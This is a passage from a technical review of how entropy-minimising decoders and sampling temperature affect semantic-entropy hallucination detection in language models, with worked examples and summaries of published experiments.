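These methods reduce disagreement at near-ties more than a fixed temperature does. If a model is split 52 to 48 between two tokens, setting $T = 0.5$ only moves the split to 54 to 46, so its samples keep disagreeing. Adaptive temperature with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a low floor must lower the temperature to about 0.04 to halve the entropy, which moves the split to 89 to 11. EM-INF also widens the more likely token's lead a little at each gradient step. Entropy is highest when the options are nearly tied, so a decoder with an entropy target sharpens most in the cases that a fixed temperature changes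 least.

Both methods keep the most likely token ranked first. Adaptive temperature also preserves the order of the other tokens, whereas Agarwal and colleagues prove that EM-INF can reorder them, assuming a sufficiently large step. Under plain gradient descent, the slope of the update implies that two tokens can swap places in a single step only if the step size exceeds $e^{H+2}$, which is about 18 for the Sotorasib split. A single step of that size would cut the split's entropy to about 0.01, far below the floor. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reordering probably explains EM-INF's advantage on difficult coding problems, but their experiments do not isolate its effect.

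### A worked case for detection

The two kinds of question from the section on temperature show what an entropy target could do to a detector. The model answers half the questions wrongly, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for its possible answers, and half correctly, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Each answer depends on a single token, and the detector scores ten samples by frequency-based semantic entropy.

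| Decoder | Ten samples agree, wrong answers | Ten samples agree, right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling at $T = 1$ | 0.6% | 60% | 0.98 |
| Adaptive temperature, $\alpha = 0.5$, floor 0.1 | 20% | 81% | 0.84 |
| EM-INF, floor 0.5 | 32% | 60% | 0.67 |
| EM-INF, floor 0.1 | 84% | 83% | 0.50 |

In the EM-INF rows, the step size is again 1, and the updates stop once the entropy is at or just below the floor. With the lower floor, this takes twelve steps for the questions the model gets wrong and five for those it gets right. Both kinds of question end up with almost the same entropy, although the model was initially far less sure of the ones it gets wrong, so the detector does no better than chance. More samples would not help much, because the two adjusted distributions are almost equally concentrated.

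Adaptive temperature does less damage because it removes a share of the entropy instead of bringing every uncertain token down to the same level. A question that starts with more entropy keeps more of it, at least until the entropy reaches the floor. EM-INF would also do less damage if it stopped early. If it stopped after five steps on each question, ten samples would agree on 46% of the wrong answers and 83% of the right ones.

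The loss of signal in this calculation is an inference from the update rule, worked out for two artificial kinds of question. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy and compute use but not semantic entropy, agreement rates or AUROC under EM-INF, so their experiments do not show how large the loss is on real questions.

### What EM-INF does for accuracy

The main experiment tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy over the five sets, in per cent.

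| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one sample | 44.2 | 40.5 | 19.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 45.1 | 40.8 | 19.6 |
| Self-consistency, four samples | 45.4 | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| Adaptive temperature | 45.3 | 43.3 | 23.1 |
| EM-INF | 46.4 | 42.0 | 21.7 |

EM-INF did better than the base model in all three cases, though adaptive temperature did better than EM-INF in two of them. These averages weight the five sets equally, regardless of size. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the 1.5-point gain comes from the two smallest sets, where EM-INF solved four more of 83 problems and two more of 90. Over all 1,619 problems, it solved about ten more. With one answer per problem, differences of this size could partly be chance.

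On undergraduate physics problems the gains were larger, from 18.6% to 23.1% for the mathematics model and from 23.4% to 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The most publicised result is on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where EM-INF raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 65 main problems from 4.6% (three solved) to 10.7% (seven solved). GPT-4o solved six (9.2%), and adaptive temperature solved five. On the 288 smaller subproblems, adaptive temperature did better than EM-INF, scoring 28.8% to EM-INF's 27.1% and the base model's 25.4%.

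EM-INF never changes which token is likeliest, so always taking the top token from its adjusted logits would produce the same text as greedy decoding. Its lead of 1.2 to 2.1 points over greedy decoding in the table must therefore come from sampling other tokens, or from chance. If the lead is real, the variety that remains after the adjustment also helps accuracy somewhat.

It is hard to tell how much variety survived in these experiments. The caption of the results table gives a temperature of 0.1 unless otherwise specified. If that temperature was also applied to EM-INF after the adjustment, two candidate tokens left at 80% and 20% would be sampled at odds of about a million to one.

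The temperature of 0.1 in the same caption may also apply to the self-consistency baseline, because the appendix gives no other temperature for it. Wang and colleagues had sampled at 0.5 and 0.7. If three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, four samples all agree about 23% of the time at 0.7 and 99.6% of the time at 0.1. Long solutions vary more than that, and the majority vote did improve Llama's score by 1.5 points. But samples drawn at 0.1 would seldom differ enough for a vote to help, so the table may understate what four more varied samples can do.

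Agarwal and colleagues also ran self-consistency on samples drawn with EM-INF. On the set of 83 competition problems, EM-INF alone matched self-consistency with four samples using about a third of the compute. Adding more samples to EM-INF then helped less and less. They attribute the shrinking gains to lower diversity, since voting helps most when varied solutions reach the same answer. This is the closest evidence about disagreement in their experiments, and it fits the prediction that the samples become more alike. However, they did not report how often the final answers agreed, or whether agreement still indicated correctness.

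The main argument for EM-INF is that it improves the answer from a single sample. Adjusting about 150,000 logits takes very little compute compared with running a model with 7 billion parameters, and the method needs no training data. It also works on programming tasks, where Agarwal and colleagues consider voting inapplicable because there is no short final answer to extract and count. Less disagreement between hypothetical repeats doesn't matter to someone who only wants one answer, but it is a problem when the same system must also estimate its uncertainty from repeats, which requires generating the extra samples anyway.

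### Selecting whole reasoning steps

A decoder can also reduce uncertainty without changing the logits, by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the highest estimated confidence. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to each step of a written solution. The model generates two, four or eight candidates for the next step, each ending at a break such as a blank line. The decoder appends the candidate with the highest average self-certainty to the solution and repeats the procedure for up to 40 steps.

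Self-certainty measures how far a next-token distribution is from uniform. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it is

$$C = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \ln(V p_j)$$

This average gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so self-certainty behaves quite differently from entropy. If two tokens share almost all the probability and the tail stays fixed, moving from an even split to a 98-to-2 split lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.10 nats. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the same move changes self-certainty by less than 0.00002. Self-certainty mostly reflects how improbable the rest of the vocabulary is, so it can be high even when two answers are equally likely.

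Selection can still make repeated runs agree. Suppose 60% of candidate steps lead to one answer and 40% to another, and the steps leading to the less common answer always score higher. With eight candidates, the decoder chooses the less common answer unless all eight lead to the other one, so it chooses the less common answer 98% of the time. Ten separate runs would all agree on that answer about 84% of the time. Lowering the temperature for a single choice between the two could not make runs agree on the less common answer, because it always favours the more common one. Real scores would separate the candidates less cleanly, so the true effect should be weaker.

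Legrand and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 500 competition mathematics problems and on 100 school mathematics problems in English and Danish. Selection consistently beat a single greedy run, and in several comparisons it equalled or beat self-consistency with a similar number of samples. In ordinary runs without selection, correct solutions had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the earliest steps, which also supports the basic idea.

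However, on 100 problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 candidates per step, accuracy was highest when selection covered only the first one to five steps, and it fell when selection continued to the end. The paper interprets the fall as over-optimisation, in which repeated selection for confidence produces brittle or degenerate reasoning. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain with only 100 problems, but a score that distinguished right from wrong in ordinary text became a poor guide when the decoder selected for it at every step.

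They did not compute an AUROC for self-certainty or check its calibration, which is how closely the share of correct answers at each confidence level matches that level. They also did not measure agreement between repeated runs with selection.

### Intervening only where the model is unsure

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, start from the observation that a few high-entropy tokens account for much of the uncertainty in a reasoning model's output. Incorrect answers to competition problems had higher total entropy than correct ones, and those few tokens made up most of the difference. Total entropy is summed over all tokens and so rises with length, which means that longer solutions could explain part of the difference.

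Their method, Minimal Test-Time Intervention, leaves the text alone until the token entropy exceeds a threshold. At that point it computes a second next-token distribution, with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added to the context, and moves away from it. If $P$ is the ordinary distribution and $\bar{P}$ the one with the added words, the decoder uses

$$\hat{P}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)^{1.5}}{\bar{P}(x)^{0.5}}$$

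This technique, called classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation. If the added words make no difference, $\bar{P}$ equals $P$ and the distribution stays the same.

The guidance is meant to reduce uncertainty, but the formula does not guarantee lower entropy. If the added words change the earlier split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the guided probabilities are 0.38, 0.45 and 0.17. G12C, the right answer, moves into first place, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.03 nats. If the added words had favoured the alternatives instead, guidance would have strengthened G12D. Guidance can therefore raise or lower disagreement, depending on the distribution that the added words produce.

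Being able to change the leading token is an advantage over EM-INF and adaptive temperature, which can only reinforce it. Yang and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight sampled runs on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. At a temperature of 0.6, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 71.3% for Ling-mini-2.0, with guidance at only 1.4% of tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, it rose from 54.2% to 62.9% at one threshold but fell to 51.7% at a lower one, so the threshold matters, the measurements are noisy, or both.

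Restricting guidance to uncertain tokens seemed to help. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 73.8% without guidance, 78.3% with guidance only on tokens with entropy above 1.5, and 71.7% with guidance only on tokens with entropy of 1.5 or below.

Yang and colleagues say their method preserves necessary diversity, and they support this with word clouds of the tokens before and after the intervention, which show words such as "however" and "perhaps" replacing plainer ones. More varied connectives within one solution are weak evidence about whether repeated solutions reach different answers. Measuring how often the final answers agree would have tested this directly, but they measured accuracy and running time instead.

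### Confident tokens and varied meanings

Answers can still differ in meaning when entropy is low at each token. Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, measured token entropy and differences in meaning for the same decoders, using ten outputs per item from Llama-3.1-8B. The decoders included chain-of-thought decoding, which starts the ten outputs from ten different likely first tokens and continues each separately, and speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The baseline was ordinary sampling with a temperature of 0.4 and top-p of 0.9.

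| Task | Decoder | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Baseline | 0.386 | 1.009 |
| News summaries | Chain-of-thought decoding | 0.315 | 1.630 |
| News summaries | Speculative sampling | 0.307 | 1.096 |
| Programming | Baseline | 0.455 | 0.548 |
| Programming | Chain-of-thought decoding | 0.399 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a passage | Baseline | 0.822 | 0.413 |
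| Questions about a passage | Chain-of-thought decoding | 0.881 | 1.531 |

Predictive entropy measures uncertainty in the token-level predictions. For summaries and programs, chain-of-thought decoding lowered predictive entropy but raised semantic entropy, so the token predictions along each path were less uncertain even though the paths ended in more varied meanings. The forced first tokens probably explain much of this, because they start each output differently and the model can then continue with high confidence.

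This makes the study a counterexample to the idea that the two entropies always fall together, but weak evidence about EM-INF, because EM-INF has no forced starts. The programming figures may also be unreliable, because Foodeei and colleagues report that their entailment model grouped code inconsistently. In theory, speculative sampling leaves the model's distribution unchanged, so its slightly higher semantic entropy may come from noise or a difference in settings.

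The decoder can also greatly increase semantic entropy. On questions about a passage, with the same model, chain-of-thought decoding raised the average number of meanings among ten outputs from 1.86 to 5.07, while exact-match accuracy fell only from 27.6% to 24.3%. A threshold set for one decoder would be wrong for the other. These averages do not show whether semantic entropy became better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

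Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* that the sum of the token entropies along a randomly sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the entropy of the whole output. But minimising that sum along fixed texts does not minimise the entropy of the whole output, because changing the probabilities also changes which texts the model is likely to produce. Although they update the parameters of a speech recognition model, the argument also applies to a decoder that lowers the entropy of one token at a time.

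EM-INF can raise the entropy of the complete answer without raising the entropy of any single token. In the artificial example of a first token with ten equally likely continuations, that token has a probability of 0.6, and its rival, which has a single continuation, has 0.4. With an entropy floor of 0.1 nats, EM-INF raises the first token's probability to about 98%. It leaves the probabilities of the ten continuations unchanged because the gradient is zero at an exact tie. The entropy of the complete answer therefore rises from 2.05 to 2.36 nats. If each continuation states a different fact, semantic entropy rises too.

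### Less uncertainty without fewer errors

EM-INF lowers the entropy of every token above the floor, whether or not the likeliest token is a good one. Errors become rarer only where that token tends to lead to the right answer, which was not always the case in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. The mathematics model's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 42.3% on one set of science and engineering problems and from 41.3% to 40.8% on olympiad problems, and it stayed at 0.6% on a set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 73.8% on a set of 500 competition problems. These changes are small, and some may be noise, but they came with the same reduction in uncertainty as the gains elsewhere.

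The clearest reported failures involve the paper's two training methods, which also minimise entropy, but by changing the model's parameters. One task was to predict which statements a particular person would agree with, given others that the person had endorsed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after it. The paper's explanation is that the model's confidence reflects broad assumptions from its original training, which are a poor guide to an individual's values. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 1.6 points on one competition set, compared with 11.4 points from training on verified answers. Its accuracy on the science and engineering problems fell from 22.4% to 19.1% or lower.

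These results do not show that EM-INF would fail on the same tasks, since training has effects that adjusting logits does not. They do support the condition that Agarwal and colleagues place on all their methods, that confidence must already correlate with correctness. A sampling-based detector relies on much the same condition, but it also needs the model's confidence to vary from question to question. A decoder that reduces the entropy of uncertain tokens to a common floor removes some of that variation even when the condition holds.

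## What happens to hallucination detection when the sampling temperature changes?

In the worked examples, moderate sharpening did little harm and sometimes helped, while strong sharpening made the detector no better than chance. Experiments on real questions support the prediction for moderate sharpening fairly well, but they provide much less evidence about temperatures below 0.3, where the examples predict the largest losses.

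### An early optimum at 0.5

Kuhn and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of Meta's OPT models, which they used without fine-tuning. They measured how often the sampled answers were right and how diverse they were, defining diversity as one minus the average word overlap between pairs. Higher temperatures made the answers more diverse but less accurate. The AUROC of semantic entropy peaked at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, as did that of a length-normalised entropy that ignores meaning. The peak was at 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA, even though the largest OPT model was much less accurate on TriviaQA (50.6%) than on CoQA (82.3%).

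The accuracy of the samples matters too, though less obviously than their diversity. The answer that Kuhn and colleagues graded came from a separate beam search, which tracks several likely texts at once. A stray wrong sample therefore could not make the graded answer wrong, but it could create disagreement on a question the model had answered correctly. Moderate sharpening removes this false alarm in the worked example.

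Clustering errors caused some of the decline at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 clustering decisions by hand and found that only 61% were right, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. More accurate clustering by meaning might therefore raise the best temperature. Light truncation, which Farquhar and colleagues later used when they sampled at temperature 1, might also raise it.

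The clearest numbers for low temperatures come from a side experiment in which Kuhn and colleagues also used beam search to draw the samples used to measure uncertainty. Diversity fell by about half, from 0.490 to 0.258, which is about as low as at the lowest temperature in their CoQA sweep. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.758 to 0.735.

The 2023 estimator of semantic entropy may have been less affected by sharpened decoding. When all samples share one meaning, it returns minus the logarithm of that cluster's summed probability, which still differs from question to question. The later versions return exactly zero for all such questions. The number of clusters is also identical for all of them, and its AUROC on CoQA was 0.66, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

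Single-cluster cases must have been common even in these early experiments. On CoQA, ten samples contained an average of 1.77 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.27 when it was right. Since every set of samples has at least one meaning, these averages imply that at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions and at least 73% of the correctly answered ones had only one.

### Which answer gets graded

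A detection experiment uses the decoder twice, once to generate the answer that will be graded and once to generate the samples used to measure uncertainty. Lowering the temperature used to generate the graded answers changes which answers are wrong, which can change the AUROC even if every uncertainty score stays the same.

In the earlier examples, the right answer has a probability of 0.3 on uncertain questions and 0.95 on the others. Suppose a detector always gives the uncertain questions a high score and the others a low score. If greedy decoding produces the graded answers, the model gets every uncertain question wrong and all the others right, so the AUROC is 1. If the graded answers are single samples at temperature 1, the model gets some uncertain questions right and a few of the others wrong. Accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5% and the AUROC falls to 0.85, even though the detector's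 scores are the same in both cases.

Lin and colleagues graded all 20 sampled answers to each question, so changing the temperature affects both the answers being graded and the uncertainty scores. One of their scores measures each answer's average similarity to the other samples, so it can single out an answer that disagrees with the rest. Another score uses the same similarities but gives all 20 answers to a question the same value.

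| Model, on TriviaQA | AUROC, score for each answer | AUROC, one score per question |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.946 | 0.865 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.894 | 0.892 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.805 | 0.818 |

Scoring individual answers helped LLaMA much more than the other two models, which did not benefit. This is probably because LLaMA often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, while LLaMA 2 tended to get all 20 right or all 20 wrong. Lin and colleagues computed the area under the accuracy–rejection curve for perfect rankings, and the results fit this explanation. For LLaMA, the area was 91.2% with a perfect ranking of individual answers and 87.0% with a perfect ranking of whole questions. For LLaMA 2, the areas were 96.9% and 96.5%, so its answers to the same question varied little in correctness and scoring them individually could add little.

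Lowering the temperature should make any model behave more like LLaMA 2 in this respect. Isolated wrong samples disappear, and the remaining errors are ones that most samples share. Under this design, accuracy could therefore rise while AUROC falls, because the errors that were easiest to detect are gone.

### A best temperature that moves

Cecere and colleagues avoided this problem by always grading a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. They varied the temperature of only the measurement samples, five per question, from 0.1 to 1.0. They tested Falcon-7B-Instruct, Falcon-40B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-8B-Instruct on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search queries), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They used 1,000 questions from each set except SVAMP, which has fewer. One language model clustered the answers by meaning, and another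 graded them.

The best temperature depended on the model and the questions. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP. Falcon-7B-Instruct did best at 1.0 on TriviaQA. The two optima that Kuhn and colleagues found therefore do not always coincide at 0.5.

The effect of temperature was large compared with the benefit of clustering by meaning. Averaged over the 12 combinations with token probabilities, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.764 at the best temperature for each combination and 0.711 at a randomly chosen one. An entropy that ignores meaning averaged 0.698 at its best temperatures. A badly chosen temperature can thus cancel most of the advantage of semantic entropy. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the whole advantage disappeared, since semantic entropy scored 0.728 at a random temperature and the simpler entropy scored 0.730 at its best temperature.

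These differences overstate what a user could gain by tuning the temperature. Cecere and colleagues picked the best temperature using the same questions they scored it on, so luck raises the best score somewhat. They chose this comparison deliberately because it was the hardest standard for their own method to meet.

The number of samples probably affects the best temperature too. Cecere and colleagues used five because earlier work had found little difference between five and ten. Results from Lin and colleagues support this at ordinary settings. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve for semantic entropy was 78.4% with five samples, 79.0% with ten and 79.2% with 20. Extra samples should matter more at low temperatures, where a second meaning rarely appears. In the example with two kinds of question, using ten samples at a temperature of 0.325 detects 69% of the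 wrong answers, while using five detects only 44%. A sweep with five samples may therefore make low temperatures look worse than a sweep with ten would.

### One sample at each of five temperatures

Because no single temperature worked everywhere, Cecere and colleagues proposed Monte Carlo Temperature, which draws each measurement sample at a different temperature. They chose evenly spaced temperatures and drew them without replacement, so five samples use 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0 once each. The method then computes the usual score from the five answers, with no tuning on labelled questions.

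The table shows the effect of the mixture by giving results on the two kinds of question for a detector that flags a question if any of its five samples disagree.

| Temperatures of the five samples | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.1 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0.50 |
| All at 0.325 | 44% | 0.1% | 0.72 |
| All at 0.55 | 75% | 2% | 0.86 |
| All at 0.775 | 87% | 10% | 0.88 |
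| All at 1.0 | 92% | 23% | 0.85 |
| One at each | 73% | 8% | 0.83 |

The mixture does worse than the three highest fixed temperatures but much better than the two lowest. Picking one of the five at random would give an average AUROC of 0.76. The samples at 0.1 and 0.325 nearly always give the model's most likely answer, so most alternative answers come from the other three. Mixing temperatures therefore protects against a bad choice of temperature, but gives a slightly lower AUROC than using the best one when it is known.

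Mixing temperatures also changes what the score estimates. The entropy of five samples drawn at one temperature estimates the entropy of the model's distribution at that temperature. If each sample is drawn at a different temperature, the samples come from five distributions, so the score is better read as a way to rank questions than as an estimate of the model's entropy at any particular temperature.

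The real results follow a similar pattern. Cecere and colleagues compared the mixture with a randomly chosen temperature and with the temperature that did best on average across other models and datasets. They measured how far each method's AUROC fell below that of the best fixed temperature, as a percentage of the best AUROC. Over 68 combinations of score, model and dataset, the average shortfall was 3.77% for the mixture, 5.34% for the best average temperature and 5.85% for a random one. The mixture beat the best average temperature in 63% of cases.

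Those overall averages combine five different scores, and averaging the published results separately for each score gives a clearer picture.

| Score | Mixture | Best average temperature | Random temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from probabilities | 3.0% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Semantic entropy, from frequencies | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Number of semantic clusters | 2.3% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
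| Entropy that ignores meaning | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| P(True) | 9.2% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

P(True) is the only score for which the mixture did worse than a random temperature. It is computed by showing the model its own sampled answers and asking it whether a proposed answer is correct, and it does not measure disagreement directly. For the three scores based on semantic clusters, the mixture did better than the overall average suggests.

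### Is the mixture as good as the best temperature?

Cecere and colleagues claim that the mixture reaches statistical parity with the best fixed temperature for all scores, models and datasets, at the 95% confidence level. Finding no significant difference can mean that two methods perform equally well, or that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

Mistral on TriviaQA is the hardest case for the claim. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.754 with the mixture and 0.824 at the best fixed temperature. If we assume the model got a quarter of the 1,000 questions wrong, the usual formula gives each AUROC a 95% interval of a little under ±0.04. The gap of 0.070 is about 2.7 times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, which is statistically significant at the 5% level even though the intervals just touch. A paired test would probably be more sensitive still, because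 both scores apply to the same questions and graded answers.

The mixture probably worsens detection with Mistral. One large gap among 68 comparisons could be luck, especially when the best temperature was chosen after seeing the results, but semantic entropy with Mistral also fell short on the other three datasets, by 4.4% to 6.3%. On TriviaQA, all five scores fell short by 7% to 9%, although they share the same samples and so are not independent evidence.

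The loss was larger on another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged answers are wrong. For the same model and dataset, it was 0.679 at the best temperature and 0.594 with the mixture. The temperature that did best on average on other models reached only 0.475, so using it here would have been worse than using the untuned mixture.

In some cases the mixture beat every fixed temperature. For Falcon-40B on SVAMP, semantic entropy scored 0.781 with the mixture and 0.768 at its best fixed temperature, 0.3. At the temperature that did best on average elsewhere, it scored 0.654, the largest loss for semantic entropy in the experiment. That temperature was probably too high, since the best one here was 0.3.

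The results support using the mixture when there are no labelled questions to tune on. A user with enough labelled questions for a model like Mistral might still recover several points of AUROC by tuning.

### When temperature makes little difference

The choice of temperature mattered much less for some models. With Llama-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, frequency-based semantic entropy scored 0.754 at the best temperature and 0.741 at a random one. On TriviaQA the two scores were 0.813 and 0.787.

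In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared hallucination detectors before and after fine-tuning three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on question answering. They drew ten samples at temperature 1 and found that fine-tuning improved the detectors based on agreement between samples. They report the same qualitative pattern at other temperatures. This suggests that the improvement isn't specific to temperature 1, but changing the temperature could still make detection better or worse for both the original and fine-tuned models.

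In their repeated runs with three random seeds, the AUROC of semantic entropy had a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.005 for the original models. A difference of 0.01 between two temperatures could therefore be real for such a model, though too small to matter much in practice. After one type of fine-tuning, the standard deviation reached 0.07 on one dataset, as large as the gap for Mistral in the mixture experiment. A single run of a fine-tuned model therefore could not reliably identify its best temperature.

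Both groups tested the same version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. With ten samples at temperature 1, Hu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.787 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA and 0.705 on Natural Questions. Cecere and colleagues' mixture scored 0.754 and 0.705. The prompts, questions, graders and number of samples all differed, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods. Still, the results suggest that plain sampling at temperature 1 is a reasonable default for this model.

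More varied samples do not always improve detection. When Hu and colleagues showed Llama-3.2-3B ten examples of short answers before asking it questions from Natural Questions, the standard deviation of its answer lengths rose from 5.0 to 9.0 tokens, but the average AUROC of the three agreement-based detectors fell from 0.727 to 0.709. The prompt may have had other effects, but the result is consistent with the false alarms seen at high temperatures, where samples differ in ways that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

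### How much is known about very low temperatures

The strongest prediction from the worked examples is that detectors approach an AUROC of 0.5 as the temperature falls to 0.1. Cecere and colleagues included 0.1 in their sweep, plotting the results for each temperature and tabulating summary comparisons. The tables are enough to bound the loss in performance in some cases.

For Llama-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, the average AUROC over random temperatures was only 0.014 below the best score. If the random draws covered the mixture's five temperatures equally and one temperature accounted for the whole shortfall, its AUROC would still have been about 0.69. With ten temperatures, it would have been about 0.62. So frequency-based semantic entropy almost certainly stayed well above chance at temperature 0.1 for this model and dataset, even with only five samples.

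This is consistent with the arithmetic of sharpening. When a model's top answers are almost equally probable, its samples still disagree at a temperature of 0.1, and the model is probably often wrong on such questions. Sampling at 0.1 could therefore catch these errors but miss those where a wrong answer has a clear lead. In the worked example, the detector lost nearly all its ability to detect errors because every wrong answer led by two to one.

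For Mistral on TriviaQA, the same calculation gives no useful lower limit. The average over random temperatures was 0.096 below the best, so some temperature must have lost at least that much, and the summary figures are compatible with detection failing completely at one of them. They do not show which temperature was responsible, and the overall averages do not separate losses at low temperatures from losses at high ones. A temperature of 0.3 can be the best available, as it was for Falcon-40B on SVAMP.

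These experiments measure well how much the wrong temperature between 0.1 and 1.0 reduces detection performance on short factual answers and simple arithmetic. The largest model in either sweep had 40 billion parameters. Expecting a large reduction at temperatures below 0.1 is an extrapolation, except at zero, where the samples are identical and the reduction is certain. Applying the results to long chains of reasoning is also an extrapolation, because small early differences can lead to different answers. The same is true of applying them to the entropy-minimising decoders, which sharpen near-ties much more than a fixed temperature does.

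These sweeps also leave open how temperature interacts with truncation. Kuhn and colleagues and Cecere and colleagues both left a detailed study of top-k and top-p truncation to later work. In the Sotorasib example, top-p truncation left only one possible answer at a temperature of 0.2, so a temperature that worked in the sweeps could fail in a system that also truncates.

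## How much of the missing signal comes from the model rather than the decoding?

Repeated answers can agree on an error even without sharpening. Suppose a model gives G12D, the wrong answer to the Sotorasib question, a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.6. Ten samples at $T = 1$ would then all agree about 90% of the time. Raising a low temperature back to 1 would rarely reveal this error, because the model gives the alternatives almost no probability. If most missed errors are like this, sharpening explains only a small share of them.

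Sampling the same questions at $T = 1$ and at a lower temperature shows whether the missing signal comes from the model or the decoding. An error is decoder-hidden if the samples disagree at $T = 1$ but agree after sharpening, and model-hidden if they agree at both settings. The table shows the expected counts for 100 hypothetical errors, with ten samples at each temperature. The model's answer probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for 40 of the errors, 0.9 and 0.1 for another 40, and 0.99 and 0.01 for the last 20. The most likely answer is always wrong.

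| | Samples disagree at $T = 0.2$ | Samples agree at $T = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Samples disagree at $T = 1$ | 11 (visible at both) | 57 (decoder-hidden) |
| Samples agree at $T = 1$ | under 1 | 32 (model-hidden) |

The lower left cell is almost empty because sharpening a single choice very rarely creates disagreement. Longer answers could add some cases to it, since their semantic entropy sometimes rises as the temperature falls.

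The split between the two hidden groups also depends on the number of samples. With 100 samples instead of ten at $T = 1$, the model-hidden group would shrink from 32 to about 7, because an answer with a probability of 0.1 would almost certainly appear at least once.

### How often errors agree at temperature 1

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between samples without sharpened decoding. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, normally drawing ten samples per question at temperature 1. Five of their seven benchmarks are public: finance and law questions, ambiguous questions (AmbigQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and images of handwritten cheques. They built the other two, one from summaries of invented financial texts and one from questions about long regulatory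 documents.

Pawar and colleagues found that single-cluster cases made up from 39% (on AmbigQA) to 99% (on the financial summaries) of the questions on which a model hallucinated. They report these shares by dataset but not by model.

These shares limit how well semantic entropy can separate errors from right answers. An error with an entropy of zero can at best tie with a right answer. If 99% of errors score zero, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.505, whatever the right answers score. With 39%, the limit is 0.805. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy scored only 0.62 with GPT-5.4, so the samples must often have disagreed even when the answer was right. That is unsurprising for questions with several valid answers. For example, one question is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction.

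Across the seven benchmarks, frequency-based semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 with GPT-5.4. It scored exactly 0.500 on the cheques, which is the score when every question is tied. The estimator that combines Good–Turing with a softer count of meanings stayed within 0.03 of the uncorrected score on every benchmark, as expected with few singletons.

In these results, the samples fell into one cluster even though the decoder did not sharpen them. The model may be the main cause of the missing signal, but the clustering method could also have put different answers together.

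### Clusters that may be too broad

Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by comparing their embeddings rather than testing for entailment. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. An answer joins a cluster if its cosine similarity to the cluster's representative is above a threshold, which they set between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the dataset. Two long summaries that differ in one figure can easily be similar enough to share a cluster, even if only one is correct.

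Suppose ten summaries are identical except that six give a company's revenue as $14.2 billion and four give it as $14.8 billion, and the two versions have a similarity of 0.95. The 0.90 threshold used for the financial summaries puts all ten in one cluster, so the entropy is zero even though the samples disagree. Clustering by entailment would probably separate the two versions, which would give an entropy of 0.673 nats.

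A graded measure can keep part of this difference. Pawar and colleagues also computed the Von Neumann entropy, which uses the table of similarities between all pairs of answers without dividing them into clusters. Scaling this table so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1 gives

$$H_{VN} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

Ten identical answers have one non-zero eigenvalue and an entropy of zero. The set with six copies of one summary and four of another has two non-zero eigenvalues, 0.976 and 0.024, and an entropy of 0.113 nats.

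With GPT-5.4, Von Neumann entropy scored 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on the cheques, where ordinary semantic entropy was no better than chance. So the answers within those single clusters varied, and the variation was related to errors. At least for this model and these two tasks, the high share of single-cluster cases is partly due to the clustering method.

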